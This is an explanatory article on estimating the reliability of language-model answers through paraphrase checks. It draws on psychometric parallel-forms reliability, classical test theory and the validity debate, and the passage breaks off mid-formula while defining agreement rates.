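# Parallel-forms reliability in psychometrics as a model for paraphrase checks on AI systems

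## Reliability, validity and asking an AI the same question in other words

A paraphrase check tests an AI system's answer by asking the same question in several wordings and comparing the replies. Researchers mostly use it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Psychologists have long used a similar procedure to find out how dependable a test is. They give people two equivalent versions of the test and compare the scores, and they call the resulting estimate parallel-forms reliability.

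Suppose someone asks a model, in three separate conversations, "Who led the first expedition to reach the South Pole?", "Which explorer's party got to the South Pole before any other?" and "Name the leader of the first team to stand at the South Pole." The three wordings have the same right answer, so if the model answers "Amundsen" twice and "Scott" once, at least one reply is wrong. The check does not show which one, though the majority answer is a natural guess. If the model answers "Amundsen" all three times, the changes of wording made no difference. Agreement alone does not show that the answer is correct, because the model could also have answered "Scott" all three times, and Robert Falcon Scott reached the Pole about five weeks after Roald Amundsen.

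How strongly a stable answer suggests a correct one depends on how often the model's answers are stable when they are right and how often they are stable when they are wrong. If a model gives stable answers to 95% of the questions it gets right and 20% of those it gets wrong, a stable answer is good evidence of correctness, but if the rate is 95% in both groups, stability is no evidence of it.

Wording affects current models' answers. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran paraphrase checks on 13 models using factual and mathematical questions. They had GPT-4.1-mini write the paraphrases, discarded those that shared too many words with the original, and used two automatic filters to remove any that had changed the meaning. They also switched off random sampling so that any change in an answer would come from the wording rather than chance. Average accuracy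 usually changed by five percentage points or less, but rewording changed whether the answer was right or wrong on up to 23% of the questions, depending on the model and the question set.

### What the terms mean

Reliability is how consistent scores are when a measurement procedure is repeated. Validity is how well evidence supports a given interpretation of a score. Both definitions follow the *Assessment Glossary* of the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME).

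Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which makes it reliable but not valid. For a healthy person at 98.6°F, it shows 100.6°F every time. Doctors commonly diagnose a fever from 100.4°F, so the reading leads to the false conclusion that the person has one, and taking the temperature again will not expose the mistake. Yet if the same thermometer shows 100.6°F for one child and 102.6°F for another, it is correct to conclude that the second child is two degrees warmer. Validity therefore belongs to an interpretation of the reading, not to the thermometer itself. In a paraphrase check on a factual question, the relevant interpretation is that the answer is correct.

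In *From Prompts to Constructs*, the psychologist Zhicheng Lin (2027) describes an unreliable thermometer that shows 98.6°F, then 103.2°F, then 95.1°F for one healthy person. No single reading from it can support a conclusion about fever. The usual rule in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, is that a measure must be reliable to be valid, but reliability alone is not enough.

A school arithmetic test illustrates the remaining terms. The construct is the attribute the test is meant to measure, here arithmetic ability. An item is a single question or task, such as 7 × 8. A test form is a set of items that meets the test's specification, and a score is the numerical result, such as 31 out of 40. A school may keep several forms so that pupils who resit the test don't get the same items again. Parallel forms measure the same thing equally well, and under NCME's strict definition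 they also have exactly the same average score and spread of scores in the population of interest. "Alternate forms" is a looser term for forms that nearly meet this definition.

In a paraphrase check, each wording corresponds to a one-item form, and the model's answer corresponds to the score. The construct is harder to name, but for the South Pole question it would be something like the model's knowledge of who got there first.

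### Three ways to estimate reliability

Psychologists cannot test a person an unlimited number of times under identical conditions, so they estimate reliability from a few measurements on many people. The resulting coefficient is roughly the share of the variation in scores that does not come from random error.

In the retest method, the same people take the same form twice, and the psychologist correlates the two sets of scores. The counterpart for a model is resampling, which means giving it the same prompt several times with random sampling switched on. Stanford AIMS Lab describes this run-to-run variation as the closest analogue of classical retest error. Unlike a model in a fresh conversation, people may remember their first answers, which can make a test look more reliable than it is.

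Parallel forms reduce the memory problem, since the second set of items is new, but writing two equivalent versions is difficult. The counterpart for a model is the paraphrase check.

A psychologist can measure internal consistency in one sitting by checking whether the parts of a single test agree, for instance whether pupils who do well on the odd-numbered items also do well on the even-numbered ones. With a model, the checker asks several different questions about the same thing and sees whether the answers are consistent. Lin cites work in which they were not, with models agreeing to both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert".

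Because each method lets a different condition vary, good results on one do not guarantee good results on another. If each South Pole question were resampled ten times, a model could answer "Scott" every time to the first and "Amundsen" every time to the second, and someone who resampled only one wording would call the answer stable.

### Checking answers without an answer key

Paraphrase checks attract people who have no list of verified answers, sometimes because no human could write one. With such a list, they would not need to infer correctness from agreement between answers.

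*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) considers models that are better at a task than any human, with chess as its main example. Leela Chess Zero plays far above human level, so a grandmaster's opinion is a poor standard for judging its evaluations. But even a beginner can verify that a position without pawns or castling rights is worth the same after the board is rotated or reflected. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, transformed them, and compared Leela's evaluations on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Most differences were small, but in 0.09% of the positions the evaluations differed by more than 0.5, half the distance from a draw to a win. The researchers could tell that at least one evaluation in each of those cases was badly wrong without knowing the true value of any position.

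They put the idea in general form. Let *P* be a relation between inputs and *Q* a relation between their true answers, such that

*P*(*x*₁, *x*₂, …) implies *Q*(*y*₁, *y*₂, …).

Suppose the checker knows that whenever inputs satisfy *P*, their true answers *y* satisfy *Q*, but doesn't know the answers themselves. If the model's outputs for such inputs violate *Q*, at least one output is wrong. A paraphrase check is a simple case, where *P* means that two questions have the same meaning and *Q* means that two answers do. Other rules relate questions with different meanings. For example, a model that gave Argentina a 50% chance of winning the 2026 football World Cup had to give it at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage.

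If a model gives contradictory answers to two paraphrases of a question, at least one of the answers is wrong. But consistent answers don't show that the model is right, since a model that gave the same reply to every question would pass every paraphrase check.

In other settings the right answer exists but the checker cannot access it. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, describe financial firms where confidentiality and compliance rules often prevent people from sharing verified answers, so agreement has to serve as a proxy for correctness. When they tested this proxy on exam questions with known answers, most of the models' errors were highly consistent.

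Philosophy poses a different problem because experts disagree about the answers. Caspar Oesterheld, who is studying whether consistency can measure a model's philosophical competence, gives the example of whether insects are conscious. People who disagree about insects can still agree that two equivalent versions of the question deserve similar answers. Models can also write the paraphrases and compare the replies, so the check can be run on a large scale with little human work. Oesterheld hopes it might eventually serve as a training signal. The main doubt is whether making models more consistent would also make them reason better.

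In a preliminary experiment, Oesterheld had models rate critiques on conceptual questions, together with 398 lightly reworded versions. Inconsistency was measured as the squared difference between a model's average ratings of the two wordings, divided by the variance of its ratings across the whole dataset. Without that division, a model that rated everything alike would look perfectly consistent. Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with error in ranking the critiques, leaving out one extremely inconsistent model. Including that model lowers the correlation to 0.19. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, was among the most consistent. Better models tended to be more consistent, but the tendency was too weak to infer a model's competence from its consistency.

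### Who has compared paraphrases with parallel forms

The explicit comparison goes back at least to 2023, when Julian Coda-Forno and colleagues gave 12 models an anxiety questionnaire in alternate forms and with shuffled answer options. They judged the reliability acceptable for six of the models. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) listed five kinds of reliability for language models and linked one of them, parallel-forms reliability, to prompt sensitivity, which is the dependence of a model's answers on the wording or layout of the request.

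Lin developed the comparison in two papers that first circulated in the summer of 2025. *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review for the 2027 volume of the *Annual Review of Psychology*, defines parallel-forms reliability for models as the consistency of scores across prompts that have the same meaning and are intended to measure the same construct. It opens with a failure of this kind of reliability, in which models had appeared to hold human-like moral preferences in dilemmas, but many of those preferences reversed when other researchers relabelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

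Lin recommends that researchers show a measure is reliable before making strong claims about what it measures, and show what it measures before making strong claims about causes. Stronger claims also need more evidence. Someone who uses a model to sort texts into categories may need to show only that it is reliable and accurate against a known standard, but someone who says that a model is anxious must also show that the concept of anxiety applies to it.

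Lin also makes clear that stability does not establish validity. A clinical thermometer in boiling water gives a steady reading at the top of its scale, but we learn little about the water from it. The same review warns that training on human ratings can produce models that give plausible wrong answers where they should admit uncertainty, and that these answers vary less from prompt to prompt. If so, a developer could raise paraphrase stability without making the answers more accurate.

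The more practical companion paper, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026), sets out six stages of research and places reliability testing before any test of validity. For parallel forms, the researcher writes prompts that keep the same meaning but differ in surface features. These versions may turn a question into a statement, label options with numbers instead of letters, reorder the options or change the punctuation. The researcher then records the average result and the spread across versions. If trivial changes alter the result substantially, the instrument is measuring features of the prompt.

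Lin also asks for resampling in independent sessions, with 5 to 100 runs or as many as a chosen level of precision requires. Resampling is needed even when the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is set to zero, because rounding differences in the computation and unannounced model updates can still change the output. Lin also asks researchers to check whether results hold across technical settings and, if the instrument will be reused, across versions of the model. This check has no counterpart in classical psychometrics.

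Both papers concern psychological claims about models, and an experiment from later in 2025 shows how tests used for such claims can be reliable without being valid. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. They reworded every item to make alternate forms and had 150 people in the United States answer both versions, since people also change some of their answers when the wording changes. Most models were about as consistent as the people were. Reversing the order of the answer options reduced the models' consistency far more than rewording did. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire when the order was reversed.

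The researchers then compared the scores with the models' behaviour in related tasks, such as writing reference letters for men and women or recommending neighbourhoods to Black and white users. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, meaning that models with lower questionnaire scores tended to show more of the bias in the task. This may be because a blunt item about women triggers a model's safety training and a request for a reference letter does not.

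Jung and colleagues tried only one task for each attribute, and another task might have given a different result. An attitude questionnaire has no answer key, so they had to choose some behaviour as the criterion, an independent standard for checking the scores. For the South Pole question, the criterion is the historical record.

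## How parallel forms estimate reliability and why stable bias escapes them

Psychologists can estimate a test's reliability by correlating scores on two parallel forms, without any external criterion. Classical test theory justifies this procedure and also explains its main weakness. An error common to both forms raises the correlation between them just as real ability does.

The theory grew out of a practical problem that the English psychologist Charles Spearman pointed out in 1904. Random error in measurements makes the correlation between two traits look weaker than it is. If two abilities truly correlate at 0.80 and the test of each has a reliability of 0.70, the test scores will correlate at only 0.56. To correct for this, Spearman needed to know each test's reliability, which he estimated by correlating independent measurements of the same trait.

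In 1910 Spearman and one of his critics, William Brown, separately published the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how a test's reliability changes with its length. Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick gave classical test theory its standard mathematical form in *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968). Psychometricians have since developed more elaborate models, but Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, describe the classical theory as still widely used.

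### A score as a true score plus an error

In the classical model, a person's score on a test form is the sum of two parts:

*X* = *T* + *E*

*X* is the observed score, *T* is the true score and *E* is random error. A pupil with a true score of 29 who guesses well and gets 31 has an error of +2. Another pupil with the same true score who has a bad morning and gets 26 has an error of −3. The teacher sees only the 31 and the 26. Because 31 can be split into two numbers in countless ways, the equation is useless without assumptions about how errors behave.

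Psychometricians assume that each person's errors would average zero over many repetitions. They also assume that errors are unrelated to true scores, so that strong pupils are no luckier than weak ones, and that errors on one form are unrelated to errors on another, so that a pupil who guessed well on Form A is no more likely than anyone else to guess well on Form B. Finally, they assume that the two forms are parallel. In the model this means that each person has the same true score on both forms and that the errors on both have the same variance. (The variance of a set of numbers is the average squared distance from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation.)

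The textbook *Psychometric Methods*, by Larry Price (2017), illustrates the model with ten invented people, whose true scores are therefore known. One has a true score of 13 but gets 12, while another has a true score of 12 but gets 14.5, so random error puts the weaker of the two ahead. Across the ten people, the variance is 9.66 for true scores, 2.11 for errors and 11.75 for observed scores. The first two figures add up to almost exactly the third, with a small discrepancy because the correlation between true scores and errors is not exactly zero in such a small group.

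The reliability of these scores is the share of the observed variance that comes from true scores, 9.66/11.75, or 0.82. We can't do this division for real people because we don't know their true scores. With two parallel forms, we can obtain the same ratio from observed scores alone.

### Why the correlation between two forms equals the reliability

Suppose a school gives Forms A and B of its arithmetic test to the same pupils. Subtracting the Form A average from a pupil's Form A score, and the Form B average from the same pupil's Form B score, gives two differences. The covariance is the mean, across all pupils, of the product of these two differences. It is large and positive if pupils who do well on one form also do well on the other. Dividing it by the product of the two forms' standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

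Each score is a true score plus an error, and a pupil's true score is the same on both forms. Writing *X*₁ = *T* + *E*₁ for Form A and *X*₂ = *T* + *E*₂ for Form B, the covariance has four terms:

cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) = cov(*T*, *T*) + cov(*T*, *E*₂) + cov(*E*₁, *T*) + cov(*E*₁, *E*₂)

The two middle terms are zero because errors are unrelated to true scores. The last is zero because errors on one form are unrelated to errors on the other. The covariance of anything with itself is its variance, so only the variance of the true scores remains:

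cov(*X*₁, *X*₂) = var(*T*)

To turn this into a correlation, we need the standard deviations. Since true scores and errors are unrelated, their variances add up, and the variance of the scores on either form is var(*T*) + var(*E*). Parallel forms have the same error variance, so both forms have the same standard deviation, and the product of the two standard deviations is simply the variance of the scores on one form, var(*X*). Therefore:

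corr(*X*₁, *X*₂) = var(*T*) / var(*X*)

If the scores on each form have a variance of 25 and their covariance is 21, the reliability is 21/25, or 0.84. The school then knows that true scores account for 21 of the 25 units of variance and random error for the other 4, although it doesn't know any pupil's true score.

Lee and Harris list several other expressions for reliability, including the variance ratio itself and the squared correlation between observed and true scores. Under the classical assumptions, these all equal the correlation between parallel forms, but only that correlation can be calculated entirely from observed scores. It equals reliability exactly only if the forms are strictly parallel, and test makers have looser grades of equivalence for forms that are not.

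Lee and Harris explain that an investigator builds two full-length forms to the same specification and gives both to one group within a short time, often on the same day. Half the group may take Form B first, so that practice and tiredness do not favour one form. The correlation between scores on the two forms estimates the reliability of either form. The method requires few statistical assumptions and is easy to calculate, but testers use it less often than single-sitting methods because it doubles the testing time and requires writing a second form.

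### How large the errors are and how repetition reduces them

A reliability of 0.84 does not show a teacher how far a pupil's mark is likely to be off. The standard error of measurement does, because it is the standard deviation of the errors, in the same units as the score. Random error accounts for the share 1 − reliability of the observed variance, so its standard deviation is:

standard error of measurement = SD(*X*) × √(1 − reliability)

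With a standard deviation of 5 marks and a reliability of 0.84, the standard error of measurement is 5 × √(1 − 0.84), or 2 marks. If the errors follow a bell curve, a pupil with a true score of 31 will get between 29 and 33 on about two forms in three, and between 27 and 35 on about 19 in 20.

This is an overall figure for the group, and Lee and Harris warn that the amount of error usually differs between high, middle and low scores. A pupil who knows nearly everything will get close to full marks on any form, but the mark of a pupil who knows half the material depends more on which items come up. The standard error has the advantage of changing relatively little from one group of test takers to another, while the reliability coefficient depends heavily on the group.

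Averaging a pupil's marks over several forms reduces random error because good and bad luck partly cancel. The true score is the same each time, so the average over *k* parallel forms still contains all of *T*, but the variance of its error is only var(*E*)/*k*. Putting this smaller error variance into the ratio of true to observed variance and simplifying gives the Spearman-Brown formula, in which *r* is the reliability of a single form:

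reliability of *k* forms = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

The same calculation applies to a test that is *k* times as long, if the added items are like the old ones. A school can also use it to estimate reliability from one sitting. If the odd-numbered and even-numbered items form parallel halves, and pupils' marks on the two halves correlate at 0.70, each half has a reliability of 0.70. Setting *k* to 2 gives 1.4/1.7, or 0.82, for the whole test.

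Further gains in reliability require many more items. A 40-item test with a reliability of 0.80 would need 190 items to reach 0.95. As a person takes more forms, their average score approaches their true score, so the value of adding items or forms depends on what a true score is.

### Why a true score need not be correct

In classical test theory, a person's true score is the average score they would get over endless repetitions of the measurement. It is not, as the name suggests, the real amount of arithmetic ability or of whatever else the test is supposed to measure. Price gives the probabilities of different scores for an invented person who takes a 25-item intelligence test. This person has a 40% chance of scoring 13, a 23% chance of scoring 14 and smaller chances of nine other scores between 4 and 18. Multiplying each score by its probability and adding the results gives a true score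 of 12.54, which the person cannot get on any single test.

Lee and Harris reject what they call the "platonic" interpretation, in which the true score definitively indicates what the test is meant to measure. Psychological constructs are often too complex and hard to define for this interpretation to be very useful scientifically. An average over repetitions is easier to define, but the true score then depends on which conditions someone decides may change between repetitions.

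Suppose a pupil with a heavy cold takes both arithmetic forms on the same morning and does badly on each. The cold lowers both scores, so its effect counts as part of the true score and contributes to the correlation between the forms. If the pupil instead takes Form B a week later in good health, the cold's effect on Form A counts as random error and reduces the correlation. A same-day estimate will therefore be too high for a school that wants to know how consistent marks are from week to week. Lee and Harris say that no choice of repetitions is right for every purpose, since the choice should depend on how people intend to use the scores.

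Suppose a paraphrase check scores a correct reply 1 and a wrong reply 0. A model's true score on the South Pole question is then the share of all suitable wordings to which it replies "Amundsen". A model that does so for 70% of them has a true score of 0.7, and its scores on individual wordings vary around that figure. A model that replies "Scott" to every wording has a true score of 0 and no random error.

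### Separating the construct from stable bias

Errors that repeat on every form are part of the true score. To keep them apart from the construct, we can split the true score into two pieces:

*T* = *C* + *B*, and therefore *X* = *C* + *B* + *E*

*C* is the contribution of the construct, *B* is the stable bias and *E* is random error as before. Price's example of a stable bias is an intelligence test written for native English speakers. Someone with another first language will tend to score below their actual ability each time they take it. The true score model counts only random error as error, so Price treats this bias as a question of validity.

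An arithmetic test has a similar problem if all its items are long word problems. Good readers will score higher on every form than poor readers with the same arithmetic ability. Suppose that differences in arithmetic ability contribute 36 to the variance of the scores, differences in reading ability contribute 54, and random error contributes 10, and that the three are uncorrelated. The total variance is then 100, and the standard deviation is 10.

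Two parallel forms made of such items share both the arithmetic and the reading. Their correlation is (36 + 54)/100, or 0.90, a level that many testers accept for important decisions about individuals. Now correlate the scores with arithmetic ability itself. The only thing that the two have in common is the construct, so their covariance is 36. The standard deviation of the scores is 10 and that of the construct is √36, or 6, which gives a correlation of:

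36 / (10 × 6) = 0.60

Most of the differences between the pupils' marks come from how well they read, but a school that looked only at the agreement between forms would think it had an excellent arithmetic test.

Giving every pupil nine forms and averaging the marks would cut the variance of the random error from 10 to about 1.1 and leave the other variances unchanged. Reliability would rise from 0.90 to 0.99, but the correlation with arithmetic ability would rise only from 0.60 to 0.63. Even with an unlimited number of forms, the correlation would still be 0.63 to two decimal places, because the remaining obstacle is the reading bias, which is the same in every form.

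Rewriting the items as plain sums would help far more. If that removed the reading bias entirely and left everything else unchanged, the total variance would fall to 46. The correlation with arithmetic ability would rise to 0.88, but reliability would fall from 0.90 to 0.78, so a school that chose the more reliable test would keep the word problems.

Lee and Harris write that bias can reduce validity but does not affect reliability. They are discussing ability estimates from item response theory, a later family of models that relates each answer to a person's underlying proficiency. They qualify the claim by adding that if the variance of the bias enters a reliability coefficient at all, it should count as true-score variance, which increases reliability. The arithmetic test is an example. Bias never adds random error, so it does not lower the coefficient as guessing does. It raises the coefficient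 if it differs from person to person, and it has no effect if it is the same for everyone, because it then has no variance.

Assuming that reading and arithmetic ability are uncorrelated simplifies the calculation but is unrealistic, since children who are good at one are often good at the other. If the two correlated at 0.5, the correlation between scores and arithmetic ability would be 0.81 instead of 0.60, while reliability would rise only from 0.90 to 0.93. The word problems would then be a much better guide to who is good at arithmetic, partly because good readers would tend to be good at arithmetic too, but the school could hardly tell this from the agreement between forms.

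Asking a model more paraphrases of a question is like giving a pupil more forms of a test. If the model usually answers correctly when asked who reached the South Pole first, but occasionally errs on an awkward wording, taking the majority answer over nine wordings will usually remove the error. The majority will still be wrong if the model has learned from its training data that Scott got there first, because it will give that answer to all nine wordings.

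### An upper limit on validity and no lower limit

The arithmetic example treats validity as a correlation, namely the correlation between the scores and the construct. This is narrower than the sense in which most psychologists now use the word, but it leads to an exact relation between validity and reliability. Suppose that random error is unrelated to the construct, as it is in the example. It then adds nothing to the covariance between scores and construct, so:

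cov(*X*, *C*) = cov(*T*, *C*)

Dividing both sides by the standard deviations of *X* and *C*, and multiplying the right-hand side by SD(*T*)/SD(*T*), gives:

corr(*X*, *C*) = corr(*T*, *C*) × SD(*T*)/SD(*X*)

The last factor is the square root of var(*T*)/var(*X*), which is the square root of the reliability. Since no correlation can exceed 1, it follows that:

corr(*X*, *C*) ≤ √reliability

With a reliability of 0.90, the word-problem test could correlate with arithmetic ability at up to 0.95. It correlates at only 0.60, as found earlier, because its true scores correlate with that ability at 0.63, and 0.63 × 0.95 is 0.60.

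A test can correlate more strongly with the construct than with its own parallel form, because both forms contain random error and the construct does not. Among Price's ten people, observed scores correlate at 0.91 with true scores, and the square of 0.91 is about 0.82, the reliability. A real criterion usually has random error too, which lowers the limit. If the school compared its test with teachers' ratings that had a reliability of 0.64, the highest possible correlation would be 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, as long as the errors in the ratings were unrelated to everything in the test scores. In a small sample, the observed correlation could still exceed this by chance.

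This does not imply a lower limit. In each row of this table, the variances add up to 100 and random error contributes 10, so the reliability is always 0.90.

| Variance from the construct | Variance from stable bias | Variance from random error | Reliability | Correlation with the construct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 54 | 36 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 36 | 54 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
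| 9 | 81 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 0.90 | 0 |

The last row could describe an "arithmetic" test whose items contain no arithmetic and measure only how well pupils read. A school could not tell from the reliability of 0.90 alone which row its test belonged in. It would know only that the correlation with the construct was no higher than 0.95. A low coefficient is more informative, because a reliability of 0.25 rules out any correlation above 0.50. In this sense, as Price also says, reliability is necessary but not sufficient for validity.

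Correlations also miss any bias that is the same for everyone. Suppose a mistake in the marking scheme gives every pupil three extra marks on both forms. Each score and the average rise by three, so every pupil's distance from the average stays the same. The variances, covariance and correlations therefore don't change. But if the pass mark is 25, pupils who earned between 22 and 24 marks now pass when they should have failed. The thermometer that reads two degrees too high has the same fault. Finding such a bias requires comparing the readings themselves with a criterion, such as a thermometer known to be accurate.

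### The dispute over validity without reliability

If validity is a correlation with the construct, it cannot exceed the square root of reliability, so a test with no reliability cannot be valid. The education researcher Pamela Moss questioned whether validity always requires reliability in "Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?" (1994). She was concerned with assessments of complex work, such as teaching portfolios, where it is hard to get independent markers to agree closely. In 1992 she had complained that demands for reliability favoured standardised tests over more complex assessments, even though the complex ones often produced more useful results. Patricia Lynne's *Theory Under Construction* (2004), a chapter on the theory of writing assessment, describes Moss's argument and its background.

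Moss drew her alternative from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. Several experts would read all the evidence about a person, form their own interpretations, and then discuss them to try to reach a consensus. Universities already make hiring and tenure decisions in roughly this way. In a 1996 paper, Moss applied the idea to teaching portfolios. Under conventional scoring, readers judge each entry without seeing the rest of the portfolio or knowing anything about the teacher. Moss asked whether experts who knew the candidate's work as a whole might reach a more valid and fairer decision. Lynne stresses that Moss wanted to supplement the principle of reliability with another approach, not to overthrow it.

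In this argument, validity means how sound a judgement about a person is, given everything known about them, and reliability means how consistent readers' scores are when they score independently. Under these definitions, the answer to Moss's question can be yes, because a group of well-informed experts may reach a sound decision even if they would have disagreed when scoring separate pieces of work.

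The psychometrician Robert Mislevy replied to Moss in the same year with *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (Mislevy, 1994). His answer depended on what reliability means. If it means only correlations between raters or a coefficient such as KR-20, which measures the internal consistency of items marked right or wrong, there can be validity without it. These statistics suit some assessments and not others. If reliability means that the evidence is credible enough for the intended conclusion, there cannot be validity without it.

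Mislevy's notion of validity includes the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the conclusion. Someone who accepts misleading or fraudulent evidence without question may reach a correct conclusion, but not a valid one. Likewise, if a model replies "Amundsen" to one wording of a question and "Scott" to two others, a person who accepts "Amundsen" after seeing only that reply is right by luck.

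*Psychometric Principles in Student Assessment* (Mislevy, Wilson and colleagues, 2002) spells out these broader meanings by treating validity and reliability as properties of an argument about a student. Validity is how well the claim is justified. Reliability is whether there is enough evidence to support it, assuming that the reasoning is appropriate and other explanations have been dealt with. In one example, a student called Sue writes an essay that uses three incidents to illustrate Hamlet's indecisiveness, and a teacher concludes that she can support a description of a fictional character with specific details. The reasoning may be sound, but a single essay may be too little evidence. If the teacher relies on a colleague's rating instead of reading the essay, the argument has another step that could fail.

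Even in this broader sense, reliability does not cover stable bias. Suppose Sue copied the three incidents from a study guide. That would also explain the quality of her essay, and ruling it out is a matter of validity. Ten more essays copied from the same guide would increase the quantity of evidence without making the claim about Sue any truer.

Mislevy and Moss were closer on practical questions than the titles of their papers suggest. In *Postmodern Test Theory*, Mislevy (1997) discusses a programme in which American school students spend hundreds of hours preparing art portfolios and raters spend hundreds more judging them. Its reliability coefficients are about as high as those of a 90-minute multiple-choice test. Mislevy says the programme would be a disaster if it were only a measuring instrument, but it also gives teachers and students across the country a shared understanding of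 good work. Mislevy and Carol Myford fitted a statistical model to the ratings to find out where raters misunderstood one another. Mislevy adds that the more an assessment is adapted to the individual, the harder it is to persuade outsiders to trust the result. He suggests audits, evaluation by other schools and several kinds of evidence.

Li (2003), in *The Resolution of Some Paradoxes Related to Reliability and Validity*, blamed unnecessary controversies of this sort on inconsistent definitions of reliability. Li proposed that psychometricians agree on a conceptual definition that doesn't depend on any statistical model. The two original opponents, Mislevy and Moss, returned to the subject in consecutive articles in the same journal. Mislevy (2004) reused the title of his earlier reply, and Moss (2004) was titled *The Meaning and Consequences of "Reliability"*.

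The Spearman-Brown formula removes part of the disagreement. If the scores of any two readers of a portfolio correlate at 0.40, a single reader's score cannot correlate with the construct above 0.63. The average score of five such readers has a reliability of 0.77 and can correlate with the construct up to 0.88. The average can therefore be fairly reliable even when agreement between individual readers is low.

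The experts in Moss's proposal discuss each case instead of averaging independent scores, so the formula does not apply to them directly. A university could still test how repeatable their decision is by giving the same portfolios to a second committee that doesn't know the first one's conclusions. Even if the two committees agreed, they might share a prejudice against an unfamiliar style of teaching.

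## Measuring the stability of one answer across paraphrases

A paraphrase check samples from a model's answer distribution, which is the share of all suitable wordings that get each answer. Suppose a model replies "Amundsen" to 60% of the suitable wordings of the South Pole question, "Scott" to 30% and "Shackleton" to 10%. Nobody can try every wording, so a checker tries a few and estimates these shares from the replies.

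If the checker had an answer key and treated each wording as a form and each answer as a score, this model's true score would be 0.6. Without a key, the checker has only names, and "Amundsen" and "Scott" can't be averaged. The whole distribution of answers then serves as the true score, since it is what the checker would find by repeating the question endlessly with new wordings. A single answer can differ from the most common one, just as a pupil's mark on one form can differ from the pupil's true score.

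### Writing and screening the paraphrases

The checker first needs a set of paraphrases, just as a test maker needs several forms that meet one specification. For some paraphrases, Faghih and colleagues added a randomly chosen tip to each request, such as reordering the clauses, switching between active and passive voice, or turning the question into a statement. For others, they asked for a tone, such as formal, casual or inquisitive. They capped word overlap with the original at 80%, so that a change of punctuation did not count as a new wording.

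Next, the checker removes paraphrases that ask for something else. Faghih and colleagues used two filters. GPT-4.1-mini checked whether both versions asked the same thing, and a smaller model tested for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The original and the paraphrase had to entail each other, so that neither contained a condition the other lacked. Five people judged about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the filters on 92% to 98% of them, depending on the question set.

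Even a small error rate matters, because each question has many paraphrases. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, agreement with human judges was 92.4%, and questions had 8.4 paraphrases on average. If every disagreement was a faulty paraphrase and these fell at random, about half of the questions would have had at least one.

Faghih and colleagues therefore repeated the GSM8K experiment using only the paraphrases that GPT-5 also accepted. They measured how often the result for the original wording, right or wrong, differed from the majority result. For GPT-3.5 this stayed at about 13% of questions, but it fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. Faulty paraphrases may have caused a third to a half of the apparent instability in these two stronger models.

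### Asking in fresh conversations

The checker gives the model each wording in a new conversation. In the same conversation, the model could repeat its earlier answers, as people may do in a retest, and its errors on different wordings would no longer be independent. Everything except the wording should stay the same, including the general instructions, the answer format and the order of any options.

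The checker also has to decide whether to leave random sampling on. Faghih and colleagues switched it off, so each wording had one answer. With sampling on, an answer can change because of the wording or by chance, and the checker needs several runs of each wording to tell the two apart. The effect of the wording is the rate at which two replies to the same wording agree, minus the rate at which replies to two independently drawn wordings agree.

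Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, made such a comparison with 42 models and 30 prompts, each worded five ways. The average similarity between responses was 0.821 when the wording was the same and 0.781 when it was different, so rewording added only a little to the variation that was already there. They measured similarity by turning each response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and comparing the lists. This suits long, open-ended responses, but for a factual question the checker needs to know whether two replies give the same answer.

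### Grouping the answers by meaning

A program that compared replies letter by letter would count "Amundsen", "Roald Amundsen" and "It was Amundsen's party" as three different answers. Comparing embeddings instead reduces this problem but does not remove it. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) points out that two replies with the same meaning can have different embeddings, so the average distance between replies can be above zero even when they all agree. The checker should therefore sort the replies into groups by meaning before measuring disagreement.

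*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple way to group replies by meaning. The method was developed for resampling, but it works equally well for paraphrases. The first reply forms a group. A program then compares each later reply with one member of every group, and adds it to a group if the two replies entail each other. If the reply fits no group, it starts a new one. The program has to take the question into account, because "Paris" entails nothing by itself but is equivalent to "The capital of France is Paris" as a reply to a question about France's capital. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge entailment because its judgements agreed well with those of human raters.

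Grouping answers corresponds to marking a school test, and can go wrong in similar ways. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. It replied "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the program put them in separate groups, which made the model appear uncertain. Whether the two replies count as the same answer depends on what the person asking needs to know.

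Groups can also be too broad. Faghih and colleagues labelled each reply to their factual questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted, so two different wrong answers, such as "Scott" and "Shackleton", count as agreeing. For the mathematical questions, they also analysed different wrong numbers separately and found variation that the right-or-wrong labels had hidden. A checker without an answer key could not use correctness labels.

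### Modal share, agreement rate and entropy

After grouping the answers, the checker can summarise how stable they are. Let *p*ₖ be the probability that a randomly drawn wording gets answer *k*. In the South Pole example, these probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

The modal share is the largest of them, here 0.6. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how the remaining 40% is divided.

The agreement rate is the probability that two independently drawn paraphrases get the same answer. Both get answer *k* with probability *p*ₖ × *p*ₖ, and adding this up over all the answers gives:

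*a* = Σ *p*ₖ²

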